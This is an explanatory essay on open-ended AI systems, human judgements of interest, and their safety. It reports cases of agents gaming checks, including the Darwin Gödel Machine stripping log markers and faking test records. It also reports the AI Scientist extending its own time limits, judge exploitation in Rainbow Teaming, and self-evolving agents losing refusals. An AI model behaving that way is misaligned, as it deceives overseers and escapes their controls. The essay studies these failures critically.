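Zhang and colleagues propose a different remedy, "open-endedness with human feedback". They compare it to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of something they can recognise but can't easily measure, such as whether a simulated robot has done a good backflip. Applied to interest, the process would go roughly as follows:

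1. Start with a language model that has already learned from human writing, and use it to judge tasks.
2. Run the open-ended system with this judge for a while.
3. Show people some of the judge's verdicts and ask for their own.
4. Fine-tune the judge on their answers, which means adjusting its weights so that its verdicts move closer to theirs.
5. Return the judge to the system, and repeat whenever its verdicts start to drift from people's.

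The repetition is essential because each update removes flaws that people have seen, and the proposer then starts to find others. For the same reason, the tasks people look at in step 3 should include plenty of those the judge scores highest, rather than being a random selection. The failures in the story experiment were among the highest-scoring texts.

Zhang and colleagues describe this as future work and report no experiment with it. A year later, OMNI-EPIC again used prompted models to judge interest, without human ratings during the run. A fair test would run one system with a fixed judge and another with a regularly updated one, then ask people who had supplied none of the feedback to compare the tasks each produced.

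Cost depends almost entirely on how long each judgement takes. A person might compare two Crafter tasks in ten seconds, and so finish 320 pairs in under an hour. Si and colleagues paid $25 for each review of a research idea, which took about 32 minutes. At that rate, 320 pairs with one reader per idea would cost $16,000 and take about 340 hours. Ten rounds of feedback would cost $160,000, and measuring agreement among the readers would at least double that cost.

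Reviews of finished projects cost even more. In their follow-up study, Si and colleagues paid $50 for each review, which took about 52 minutes. They also paid the researchers who carried out the ideas $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or roughly $2,700 per idea, excluding computing costs. The AI Scientist produced complete papers for less than $15 each. When a human review costs more than the work it evaluates, people can check only a small sample, and the model has to judge the rest.

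Human feedback also can't remove faults that people and models share. Expert reviewers were too optimistic about the model's research ideas, and a judge trained on their first impressions would learn the same optimism. People are also no better than a model at recognising a stepping stone whose use nobody has foreseen.

### Whose interest the model learns

The studies of "human notions of interestingness" measured the taste of particular groups. OMNI's researchers chose the 15 interesting tasks in Crafter. The mathematics ratings come from people who signed up for a study about mathematics and from olympiad competitors. The reviewers of research ideas were mostly doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, and the 2024 study could recruit only people in the United States. These studies weren't designed to compare cultures, so they can't show whether a model that matches one group would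 match people elsewhere.

How interesting people find a problem depends on their experience. A beginner may enjoy a problem that an expert finds routine, and may find no interest in one that an expert loves. One of the most common reasons olympiad competitors gave for liking a problem was that its solution needed no sophisticated theorems, which someone who knows few theorems cannot appreciate. *A Matter of Interest* leaves open which people a model should match. It suggests that a tutor should match the learner's level, while a system that chooses research problems may have to meet a higher standard.

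Averaging everyone's taste doesn't settle the question. Suppose two equally large groups rate three tasks from 0 to 100:

| Task | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| B | 10 | 90 | 50 |
| C | 55 | 55 | 55 |

A judge that matches the average perfectly will choose C, which is nobody's favourite. Over thousands of choices, it would fill the archive with tasks that everyone finds mildly interesting and drop the ones some people love.

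In Picbreeder, by contrast, each visitor followed their own taste, and the crescent, doughnut and dish that led to the skull survived because a few individuals liked them. The nearest equivalent for a language model would be to use several judges with different tastes and keep any task that at least one of them accepts. This would preserve more of the disagreement among people, as the combined ratings in the mathematics study did, but it would also let more dull tasks through.

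## Whether seeking the interesting serves human goals

A judge that perfectly matched people's sense of what is interesting could still approve things that hardly anyone wants. People find epidemics and computer break-ins fascinating, and a new pathogen or a new exploit (a way to use a flaw in software to attack it) can be surprising and lead to further discoveries. Judging by interest alone gives no reason to reject either one.

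### Interesting but unwanted

Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness doesn't exclude such results either. Suppose a system designs viruses and a virologist follows its work. If the designs keep getting harder, and studying earlier ones makes later ones easier to predict, the system is open-ended for that virologist, however deadly the viruses are. Sheth and colleagues give a similar example of a system that produces a stream of scientific discoveries. Most may be harmless, but some help people make dangerous biological agents. Hughes and colleagues also warn of discoveries with both good and harmful uses, and consider the danger greater if the system can act on them immediately.

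Selecting for interest could even make dangerous results more common. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposals are dangerous, and the judge accepts 20% of the harmless ones but 60% of the dangerous ones because they sound more dramatic. It accepts 198 harmless proposals and 6 dangerous ones, so the dangerous share rises from 1% to about 3%. These rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. But even a judge that accepted both kinds at the same rate would put some dangerous results in the archive, where the system would use them as stepping stones.

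In OMNI-EPIC, a working exploit could pass the second check, which tests for interest, by being new, creative or useful. That check doesn't cover harm, so Faldor and colleagues had to ask for harmless designs separately.

Whether people want a result also depends on who will use it. A security team wants to find the exploits in its own software before an attacker does. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended methods can make AI models more robust by generating varied attacks to test them with. The same exploit might help the team or the attacker, so a judge can't determine from a description alone whether finding it is a good idea.

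Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, illustrate the problem with two imaginary societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything, including better ways to make biological or nuclear weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may tell each other, which would probably slow progress badly. Ecoffet and colleagues don't claim to know the best arrangement between these extremes.

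### Three levels of incentive

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish between what designers want, what their search rewards and what the resulting agents pursue. They apply the distinction to biological evolution, treating it as if someone had set it up to produce a beneficial general intelligence. OMNI, which came later, fits the same scheme:

| Level | Evolution | OMNI |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective: what the designers want | A beneficial general intelligence (assumed for the argument) | An agent that keeps learning worthwhile skills |
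| Explicit incentives: what the search rewards | Survival and reproduction | Learning progress on tasks that the language model doesn't call boring |
| Agent incentives: what the agents pursue | Food, sex and other things people desire | Whatever the agent has learned to pursue in training |

Things can go wrong between any two levels. A designer who wants a clean floor might reward a robot vacuum cleaner for collecting dirt, and the robot might learn to puncture its bag and collect the same dirt over and over. Here the explicit incentive poorly matches the ideal objective. An agent can also learn to pursue something that was correlated with reward during training, then keep pursuing it in situations where it no longer makes sense.

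In a conventional search, the explicit incentive usually matches the goal directly. For example, a designer who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the incentive is more of a guess about what will eventually lead to good results. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to someone who regulates an economy or allocates research funds, and they expect such indirect influence to be harder to control.

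A model of interestingness brings the explicit incentives closer to one part of what designers want. Ecoffet and colleagues note that designers also want to avoid causing harm, even if they never write it down, but the question put to the judge does not cover harm. The judge also does not address the agent's own incentives. It approves a task without checking what the agent learns from it, so an agent could practise an approved task such as pushing a cube into a zone and learn only to drive to the zone.

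Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubts that open-ended search needs a separate kind of safety research. In the Alignment Newsletter's *Newsletter #115*, he expects it to raise much the same problems as ordinary reinforcement learning, but in a harder form. The vacuum cleaner example supports his view, since nothing about its failure is specific to open-ended search. Shah does agree that it is much less clear how far anyone could control the outcome of an open-ended search, even if they knew what outcome they wanted.

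### The case of evolution

Evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, but human desires only partly serve those ends. Hunger helped our ancestors stay alive, but Ecoffet and colleagues observe that in rich countries more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation. Sexual desire reliably led to children until people invented contraception.

Ecoffet and colleagues argue that this departure was good on the whole. Reason first helped people survive, but they can also use it to question their desires and build institutions for other purposes. A society that ruthlessly maximised reproduction would have no use for much of what people value, such as creativity, love and justice. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore credit nearly everything of moral worth to humans having "transcended" the incentive that produced them.

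However, the people who approve of this departure are the ones who made it. A designer who wanted as many human descendants as possible would consider contraception a failure. Developers of an open-ended AI would be in that designer's position, and the AI would be in ours. If the AI came to pursue its own goals, it might approve of the outcome by its own standards while its developers were horrified.

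Ecoffet and colleagues avoid this conflict by assuming that evolution's ideal objective was a beneficial intelligence. Under that assumption, survival and reproduction were only a crude means to that objective, and people came closer to it by abandoning them. AI designers who rewarded the wrong thing could be in the same situation. The standard example in AI safety is a superintelligent machine that is told to make paperclips and turns the planet into them. The machine could understand that its goal is trivial and pursue it anyway. Its designers would be very glad if it stopped following its incentive.

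The paperclip example relies on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's capability and its goals are independent. If this is right, a capable agent that drops a bad goal won't necessarily adopt a better one. Ecoffet and colleagues mention a more hopeful possibility. If moral realism is true, and some moral claims are objectively true, capable agents may be more likely to reason their way to the same moral judgements as people. But philosophers disagree about moral realism, and an agent could recognise a moral truth without acting on it.

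Evolution offers little reassurance to designers who want control. It shows that a search can produce agents whose goals are far from what the search rewards, and that this can turn out well for the agents. It is also a single case, and the biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that human-level intelligence probably wouldn't appear if the history of life ran again. Ecoffet and colleagues consider the evidence on this mixed.

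People's attempts to steer living things have also had mixed results. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and breeding can make foxes tame in only 30 generations. However, an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia caused great ecological damage without solving the problem they were brought in for. One likely difference is that a breeder can see how tame each fox is and choose the parents in every generation, while nobody had that control over the toads once they were loose. If so, designers have the best chance of steering traits that they can observe and keep selecting for, but a model that judges only what is interesting does not select for tameness or safety.

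### Why approval may not last

Sheth and colleagues argue that nobody can establish the safety of an open-ended system by approving it once, because it will go on to produce things unlike those its examiners saw. They state this formally, using the same kind of observer as Hughes and colleagues. Write R(t, T) for the harm that an observer who has seen t artifacts expects from artifact number T. The observer considers an artifact acceptable if this is no more than some limit ε. Approval fails if there are times t < t′ < t* such that:

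R(t, t′) ≤ ε and R(t, t*) > ε

That is, one artifact passes and a later one doesn't. For example, a chemistry system might design a safe solvent and later a nerve agent. Sheth and colleagues define a failure of alignment the same way, but measure how far an artifact departs from human values instead of how harmful it is.

The formula defines a failure but doesn't show that one is likely. Novelty guarantees that the system will keep producing artifacts that are harder to predict, but these can be harmless. A system that kept finding deeper strategies for Go could surprise people forever without hurting anyone. Approval can also fail without novelty, since a chatbot that never changes may give a safe answer today and a dangerous one tomorrow. Sheth and colleagues grant that their alignment claim requires some notion of human values in addition to novelty and learnability.

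The formula also misses what is probably the most worrying case, in which the observer approves an artifact that turns out to be harmful. Both estimates use what the observer knows at time t, so, read literally, the formula describes a later artifact that the observer can already recognise as too risky. Novelty makes mistaken approval more plausible, because someone who can't predict what a system will produce will often struggle to predict its effects. But this argument is informal and doesn't establish how often such mistakes would happen.

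Running a system indefinitely makes harm nearly certain only if the risk doesn't fall fast enough. Suppose each new artifact independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being seriously harmful. Over 10,000 artifacts, the chance of at least one harmful artifact is about 63%, and it approaches certainty if the system never stops. If the risk instead starts at 1% and halves with each artifact, that chance never exceeds 2%. Sheth and colleagues' conditions are compatible with both scenarios.

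Learnability offers some reassurance, because an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting any given future artifact. Examiners could therefore use what they had learned to approve the system repeatedly. However, they can keep learning and still fall behind. Suppose an observer who has seen t artifacts predicts artifact T with an error of T − t. The error on the next artifact is always 1, so the observer keeps up. An error of T − t/2 also meets both conditions for open-endedness, but the error on the next artifact is then 6 after 10 artifacts and 51 after 100. These errors also cover only the features the observer chose to predict. A chemist who gets better at predicting the structure of new compounds may not get better at predicting which ones are poisonous.

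Researchers could measure some of this unpredictability. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest running an open-ended search for a while, then splitting it into several copies that continue with different random choices. If the copies keep producing similar things, examining one reveals something about the others. If they quickly diverge, approval of the shared starting point gives much less assurance about what the search will produce later.

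Sheth and colleagues raise two further problems that repeated approval may not solve. Parts that are acceptable separately can behave badly together, as when Motif's agent combined two reasonable rewards and learned to succeed by hallucinating. People's values may also change in response to what the system produces. A judge could then increasingly agree with people because their values had moved towards the system's output.

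### Human values in the judge

A language model used to judge what is interesting may also have learned from human writing what people consider harmful. The same books that make epidemics exciting also treat them as disasters. When asked for a worthwhile task, the model might therefore avoid suggesting the design of a pathogen, even if nobody had told it to. Novelty search can't do this because its formula doesn't account for harm. If language models do avoid harmful tasks in this way, Hughes and colleagues have a further reason to let foundation models steer open-ended systems.

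Scott Alexander makes a related suggestion in his blog post *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He thinks language models are surprisingly well suited to learning moral principles, because developers could tell one to be moral in the sense found in human literature. But he thinks researchers must first learn to make AI systems follow any instructions reliably.

Language models have plausibly learned a good deal about human values, but a judge also has to use that knowledge when prompted about something else. Motif's results suggest that the prompt's wording matters a great deal, since one added sentence could change what its agent pursued. A judge might call a pathogen interesting when asked about interest, even if it would call the pathogen harmful when asked about harm. The studies that compared models with people on mathematics problems and research ideas didn't test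 this. Researchers could test it by showing a judge pairs of equally novel tasks, one of them dangerous, and asking only which is more interesting.

Some researchers also hope that groups of agents in an open-ended system will learn to cooperate without anyone controlling them. Sheth and colleagues reply that cooperating agents aren't necessarily safe. They can cooperate on something harmful, and good behaviour in a short, controlled experiment may not last in a system that keeps changing.

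Hughes and colleagues claim more broadly that any superhuman AI must be open-ended, because it would have to make its own discoveries to do things no person can do. They doubt that a fixed set of human data could efficiently teach an AI to make discoveries, partly because people rarely record in full how ideas and inventions come about. They also think people will need new discoveries to manage the risks of superhuman AI.

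Even if Hughes and colleagues are right that superhuman AI requires open-endedness, that doesn't make open-endedness good for people. Someone who considers superhuman AI too dangerous could accept their argument and conclude that nobody should build powerful open-ended systems. Hughes and colleagues conclude instead that researchers should work on safety and open-endedness together, and shouldn't build systems whose creations people can't understand. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to direct an open-ended system effectively towards an objective while keeping it open-ended.

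### The claim that curiosity would protect people

Elon Musk has gone further and argued that an AI's curiosity could keep people safe. In 2023, discussing his new company xAI, he said the best safety plan he could think of was to build a "maximally curious" AI that tries to understand the universe. He expected it to favour humanity because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, since someone would have to choose whose morality to use. Unlike OMNI, whose judge tries to predict what people find interesting, Musk's plan depends on what the AI itself would find interesting.

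Alexander replied that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies rarely benefits the flies. A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, or make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It might also lose interest in happy humans, just as scientists have built colonies of happy, healthy rats to see what would happen and then gone back to less pleasant experiments. An AI also wouldn't need to keep a whole society alive to study people if it could examine a few thousand and simulate the rest.

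He also doubted that anyone could build such an AI. Developers can reward behaviour that looks curious, but many different goals produce the same behaviour in training. For example, an AI that wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system might explore jungles and send probes to distant moons. Once it was powerful enough, it might prefer to empty the solar system, because that would leave nothing to be uncertain about. Alexander suspected that most formal definitions of curiosity have some boring thing that satisfies them better than people do.

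The experiments with curiosity formulas support two of his objections. The noisy television, which traps agents that seek prediction error, is the sort of boring thing he had in mind. Rewards for learning progress avoid that trap but eventually run out, so they give an agent no lasting reason to stay interested in people. These agents were simple, so their behaviour is weak evidence about a superintelligence. However, Musk's plan needs curiosity without either flaw, and nobody has shown how to build it.

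Musk could answer that humanity would stay interesting because it keeps changing. In Hughes and colleagues' terms, humanity would then have to remain open-ended to an observer far more capable than people. Their example of the alien whom no aircraft design surprises suggests that humanity might not.

Musk has since repeated the claim with more obvious doubts. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reports that Musk thought AI would "most likely" be good for people, but that he would want to be around to see it even if it wasn't. He called a maximally curious AI "the safest AI" in a video quoted in The News' *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won’t save humanity*, but described this as his intuition.

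Musk defended the argument at more length in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that he was talking only about probabilities, and that xAI's model Grok might not follow its mission. If Grok did follow it, he argued, it would want to see how humanity develops. He said that eliminating people would free only enough resources for a tiny increase in the number of robots, and would destroy all the information associated with humanity. Patel asked whether people are really the most interesting collection of atoms, and Musk answered that they are more interesting than rocks.

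That answer makes the wrong comparison. A curious AI with complete power would preserve people only if they were more interesting than anything else it could do with the same resources, not just more interesting than rocks or more copies of the same robot. As Patel pointed out, the AI might turn those resources into something more interesting than people. Musk's point about information has some force, because people would be hard to recreate once lost. But it might justify keeping only records or a small population, with no guarantee that anyone would live well.

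Patel also objected that scientists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union made real discoveries, so a talent for finding the truth doesn't ensure good values. Musk replied that people stuck in such a system don't necessarily believe in it. This may be true of some of them, but it doesn't explain why an AI that is good at physics would care about people.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also criticises the plan. Its online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, argues that training an AI to seek truth wouldn't reliably make it care about truth, and that people would be in danger even if it did, because keeping them happy and free is an inefficient way to produce truths. As evidence for the first point, it cites Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" after it was told not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long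 as they were well substantiated. The episode shows that instructions can backfire badly, but it is weak evidence of what a much more capable system would want.

In the same interview, Musk said that people won't control something vastly more intelligent than themselves. He described his aim as maximising the "scope and scale of consciousness", which doesn't mention people. Zvi concludes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk doesn't seem very concerned about human survival as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. This is harsh, since Musk argued throughout that an AI with this aim would keep people. But on his account people survive only as a means to the aim, so they would lose that protection if the AI found a better means.

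By August 2026 Musk was using the loss of control as a reason to hurry. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, relays a report by The Information that Musk told staff at Cursor, a company SpaceX had bought, that AI will inevitably become impossible for humans to control. He reportedly concluded that SpaceX's AI division must build it before other companies do. Landymore objects that if nobody will be able to control it, it doesn't matter who builds it first. It could matter if, after its first developers lost control, the AI kept the values they had given it. But those developers would have to get the values right while they could still correct them.

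Alexander's 2023 post suggests that it is safer to build an AI that follows orders first and then order it to be curious, because developers can tell it to stop if it starts dissecting people. They can't count on an AI that values curiosity above everything else to stop when they ask.

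## What self-directed systems have done against their designers' wishes

AI systems that set their own tasks, or change themselves as they work, have done things their designers didn't want. The main causes in the documented cases are a faulty test of success, a weak boundary around the system, and a change in the agent itself. Many of these cases come from researchers who chose to report a surprise, so they show what can happen but not how often.

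### Faulty tests of success

Some of the oldest cases come from digital evolution, in which programs inside a computer copy themselves with random changes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collected first-hand accounts from researchers, who until then had mostly shared these stories with one another. Its sequel, *AI Finds A Way*, retells a case from 2001 in which Wilke and colleagues tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. They tested each mutant separately and discarded any that copied faster than its parent. Copying rates still rose, because the organisms had evolved to stop copying in response to the test's particular inputs, so they passed the test and then copied quickly elsewhere.

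In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to connect electronic parts into a circuit that would produce a steady wave. One circuit earned a near-perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The algorithm had built a radio receiver, which amplified signals from computers in the laboratory. Those signals were steady enough to score well because each test lasted only two thousandths of a second.

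The Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code, defeated a check on false reports. Its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote a convincing record of a passing software test that it hadn't run. Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 150 rounds to see whether it could fix this. They had the program add special markers to its log whenever it really used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model was only imitating tool use, and the agent lost points.

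One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by reducing the false reports. Another scored a perfect 2 after two rounds of changes without solving the problem. It removed the markers from the log, against its instructions, so the check had nothing to detect. The archive records every change to the code, which made the cause easy to trace. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and found that agents gamed the check more often when they could see it. Hiding a test therefore seems to help, but it didn't prevent this case.

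The agent may not have been trying to cheat. A comment in its new code describes the change as a switch to a more structured log, which is normal programming practice. The system would have favoured the change for its high score whatever the agent's reason. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behaviour in their main experiments.

Using a language model as the judge doesn't remove the problem. *AI Finds A Way* describes ACES, a system that generates varied programming puzzles. One model writes each puzzle, and another labels the skills it requires, which determines its place in an archive like the one in MAP-Elites. In a test that started with only three puzzles, the first model began writing simple code with comments that falsely described it as using advanced skills. The second model copied these descriptions into its labels, so the archive seemed to fill with varied puzzles.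 The researchers fixed this by showing the second model only the code. A model that judges how interesting a task is could make the same mistake if it reads the proposer's description of the task.

Rainbow Teaming searches for varied prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers, so that developers can find the model's weaknesses. At first, a second model acted as judge and scored how unsafe each answer was. The search found prompts that led the judge to rate safe answers as unsafe, and filled its archive with them. The developers switched to a judge that compares answers instead of scoring them, which was harder to exploit.

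People can make similar mistakes. In a 2017 experiment, people watched video clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the ones in which it seemed closer to grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to hold the object. The researchers added visual cues to make depth easier to judge. Using human feedback to correct a judge of interest could fail in the same way, because people can only correct the errors they can see.

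Whidden trained an agent to play the video game Pokémon Red, rewarding it whenever the screen looked sufficiently different from all earlier screens. The agent soon left its starting room but then stayed in one part of the first town, where moving water, flowers and characters kept producing images different enough to earn the reward. Whidden found the cause by examining the place where the agent was stuck. After Whidden raised the threshold for novelty, the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

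Researchers may also be looking for surprises of this kind. Batra and colleagues searched for as many ways as possible for a simulated humanoid robot to move, including ways that hardly involved its feet touching the ground. They also removed the rule that ended a trial when the robot fell. They had assumed that it couldn't move forward without using its feet, but it dropped to the ground and slid along on its hips. An earlier search with MAP-Elites had found that a six-legged robot could flip over and move on its back. Both results fit what the designers had asked for, though a designer who wanted a robot that walks would call them failures.

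### Weak boundaries

Some systems get around a limit that their designers took for granted. Baker and colleagues (2020) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground, where each team's progress made the other's task harder. In an early version the playground had no edge, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. After the researchers enclosed the area, the hiders learned to push a ramp through the new boundary so that the seekers couldn't use it to climb into their shelter.

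The AI Scientist, which runs its own machine-learning experiments, caused problems outside a simulation. Lu and colleagues report that in one run it wrote code that restarted itself, and processes multiplied until someone stepped in. In another, it saved a copy of its results at every training step and used nearly a terabyte of storage. When experiments exceeded their time limit, it sometimes tried to extend the limit in the code instead of making the experiments faster. It also occasionally imported unfamiliar software libraries, which Lu and colleagues considered another safety concern.

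These incidents look more like careless programming than attempts to escape. Extending a time limit is an obvious way to let a slow experiment finish, and the system had permission to edit its experiment code. A time limit needs to be somewhere the system can't change it. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they put few restrictions on what the code could do. They also saw benefits from this freedom, because the system had fixed an error in every run that produced a paper. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, the 2026 paper on the system, repeats the account of the time limits and still describes the system's direct isolation as minimal.

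In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored, so they were focused on the evaluation rather than exploring open-endedly.

### Changes in the agent itself

A system can also become less safe while its tests and boundaries stay the same. *Absolute Zero*, in which a language model writes programming problems for itself and solves them, gave an early warning of this. The version built on Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, several times produced alarming text while reasoning. In the published example, it wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The developers called this the "uh-oh moment" and concluded that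 such systems still need human oversight.

The model didn't do anything harmful in this example, and the text is weak evidence that it had acquired a new goal. Part of its job was to set problems that it couldn't always solve, so its talk of outsmarting machines may have been an exaggerated description of that job.

Testing a system before and after it changes itself gives better evidence. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports such tests for several systems, including four Absolute Zero models built on Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba. All four gave unsafe responses more often after training on problems they had set themselves. In a separate run of 200 training steps, safety declined gradually. An agent called SEAgent, which learns to use a computer by practising what it recently failed at, stopped refusing some harmful instructions and stopped avoiding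 fraudulent websites.

*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) found a similar decline in models from three families, using Absolute Zero and another self-training method called EVOL-RL. These models had already been trained to follow instructions and at first refused nearly all harmful requests. Most of the decline came in the first 200 of 500 steps. The table compares this result with two of Shao and colleagues' experiments, in which only the system around the language model changed.

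| What changed | Language model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights (*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*) | Qwen, Gemma and Llama models | Harmful requests refused | 96–99% | about 70–75% |
| The agent's memory (Shao and colleagues) | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| | | Harmful coding requests fulfilled | 0.6% | 20.6% |
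| The agent's workflow (Shao and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-72B | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| | | Harmful coding requests fulfilled | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The drop in the first row is large and appears in all three families, but a before-and-after comparison can't show that self-chosen tasks caused it, because further training on tasks chosen by people might also have weakened the models' earlier safety training. A model that refuses less often may have become more inclined to do whatever anyone asks, without having acquired harmful aims.

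In the memory experiment, a coding agent worked through a set of real software problems three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. Shao and colleagues then gave it those notes while it handled harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points, even though the notes came from ordinary software repairs. Telling the agent to treat the notes as reference material and decide for itself brought the rate back up to 66.9%. The agent's behaviour therefore depended partly on how the prompt presented the notes, which is evidence against a lasting change in its aims.

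*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also found that agents became less safe after learning from harmless experience. It attributed much of the effect to records of tasks the agents had carried out, which seem to make an agent more likely to carry out the next request. Adding records of refusals reduced the unsafe behaviour but made the agents refuse too many harmless requests.

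The workflow result may have an even simpler explanation. Shao and colleagues used a program that searched for the best way to organise a model's work on coding problems. Over 20 rounds, the workflow changed from one attempt at each problem to three attempts and a final step that combined them into one answer. The final step tended to choose the most detailed answer, and refusals contain little detail. If each attempt had an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals only 4.8% of the time (0.363³). The measured rate was 5.6%. Attempts at the same request are unlikely to be fully independent, but the calculation shows that refusals could almost disappear without the model becoming any more willing to do harm.

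An agent that learns from experience can also do more damage when its measure of success is faulty. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service by an agent that remembered its past cases and the ratings customers gave. It behaved safely until about round 60. Shortly before that, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to get good ratings. When Shao and colleagues gave seven leading models invented histories of this kind, the models chose actions against the interests of the customer or the company in 71.8% of cases on average. They never did so without the histories. Because the researchers wrote the histories to mislead the models, the figure shows how easily the models can be misled, not how often this would happen in normal use.

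Agents that save methods from successful attempts as reusable skills can also save unsafe steps from those attempts. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) tested 21 combinations of agent and learning method, all using the language model MiniMax-M2.7. Learning made the agents more useful on ordinary tasks in 15 combinations, but it also increased the harm they did on malicious tasks in 17.

Shao and colleagues also had eight models write a software tool for a harmless task and then use it where security mattered. The models acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. This experiment didn't compare the models with earlier versions of themselves, so it shows that they often write or use tools carelessly, but not that experience made them worse.

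### How many cases come from choosing by interest

None of these cases came from a system choosing tasks because a model judged them interesting. The Darwin Gödel Machine selected agents by test score and number of offspring, Absolute Zero rewarded problems the model could learn from, and SEAgent practised its recent failures. The AI Scientist's language model rated its ideas for interest, but the unwanted behaviour came later, when the system ran its experiments. In Pokémon Red, a formula for novelty set the reward, and in ACES, the second model sorted puzzles by skill.

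Motif comes closest to a failure caused by a model of human interest. A language model's preferences shaped the rewards of an agent that learned to succeed by hallucinating, but those preferences were about events in a game, and the trick relied on a faulty success test. OMNI-EPIC chose tasks by interest, and some of its success tests were easier to pass than its designers intended, but those errors were in the tests' code and were unrelated to the judgement of interest.

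The lack of cases is weak evidence that choosing tasks by interest is safe. The agents in OMNI and OMNI-EPIC could only move around and handle objects in small simulated worlds, with no files to delete and no harmful requests to refuse. A fairer test would start with two copies of a language model that has had safety training. One would practise tasks chosen for interest, and the other an equal number chosen only for learning progress. Researchers would measure how often each copy refused harmful requests before and after the practice.

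## Keeping exploration within human goals

The builder of an open-ended system can't approve its tasks in advance, because the system hasn't invented them yet. The builder can still decide what the system is for and what it can affect, and can check its proposals as they appear. Much of the advice on how to do this was published without tests. Ecoffet and colleagues set out research directions in 2020, and Sheth and colleagues proposed further safeguards in 2026, but neither paper reports its own experiments.

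### Stating the purpose

If a household robot learns whatever interests it, it might search someone's bag, break something fragile or enter a forbidden room. *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) gives these examples and proposes that the robot should have a purpose, which is something its designer or user wants from it, such as sorting fruit into containers. The robot stores the purpose in a form that doesn't depend on where it is. It could serve the same purpose by putting bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case in one kitchen, and by putting apples in a pot and pears on a plate in another. Robot and user are aligned if they would count the same results as success in every kitchen.

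A purpose can still leave a lot to explore. A user who wants one bowl of sorted fruit needs a robot that knows one way to sort it. Another user might want a robot that can later carry out any request to do with fruit. For the second user, Baldassarre and colleagues score the robot by its average competence over everything that fits the purpose:

score = (sum of competence at each result that fits the purpose) / (number of such results)

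Suppose four results fit the purpose, and the robot always achieves one of them and never the other three. The first user is satisfied, but the robot scores only 1/4 for the second user. Learning skills outside the purpose doesn't raise the score unless they help with skills inside it.

Users rarely state a purpose completely the first time. In a thought experiment by Baldassarre and colleagues, a user asks a robot to visit people during the day and gives it 1 point for each visit. The robot also visits people at night, because the purpose doesn't mention nights. The user then adds a penalty of 10 points for night visits and a reward of up to 1 point for recharging at night. The user found the gap by watching the robot, which is fine when a mistake wakes someone up but not when it could injure them. When a mistake could cause injury, Baldassarre and colleagues suggest that the designer build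 in ethical limits as permanent, high-priority needs.

*Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre, 2025) tested a simple version with a simulated robot arm, three coloured cubes and two boxes. The user says, for example, "learn to manipulate blue objects", and a language model picks the relevant objects from a list of those in view. The arm starts near one of them and explores, with equally weighted rewards for novelty, for being within 15 centimetres of a relevant object, and for lifting it at least 5 centimetres.

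With a purpose, the arm became much better at handling the cube the purpose named than two versions without one. It learned to put that cube in a box, which the other versions hadn't begun to learn. It did somewhat worse with the cube the purpose didn't name, and this loss directly measures how much the purpose reduced discovery. The loss matters little if the user never wants the other cube, but more if handling that cube would have been a stepping stone to something useful.

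Each purpose had only three training runs. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the purpose from that of the reward. Lifting a cube is a step towards putting it in a box, so a robot rewarded for lifting any cube might also have learned to use the boxes. One of the versions without a purpose also started near objects, so the starting position alone doesn't explain the gain.

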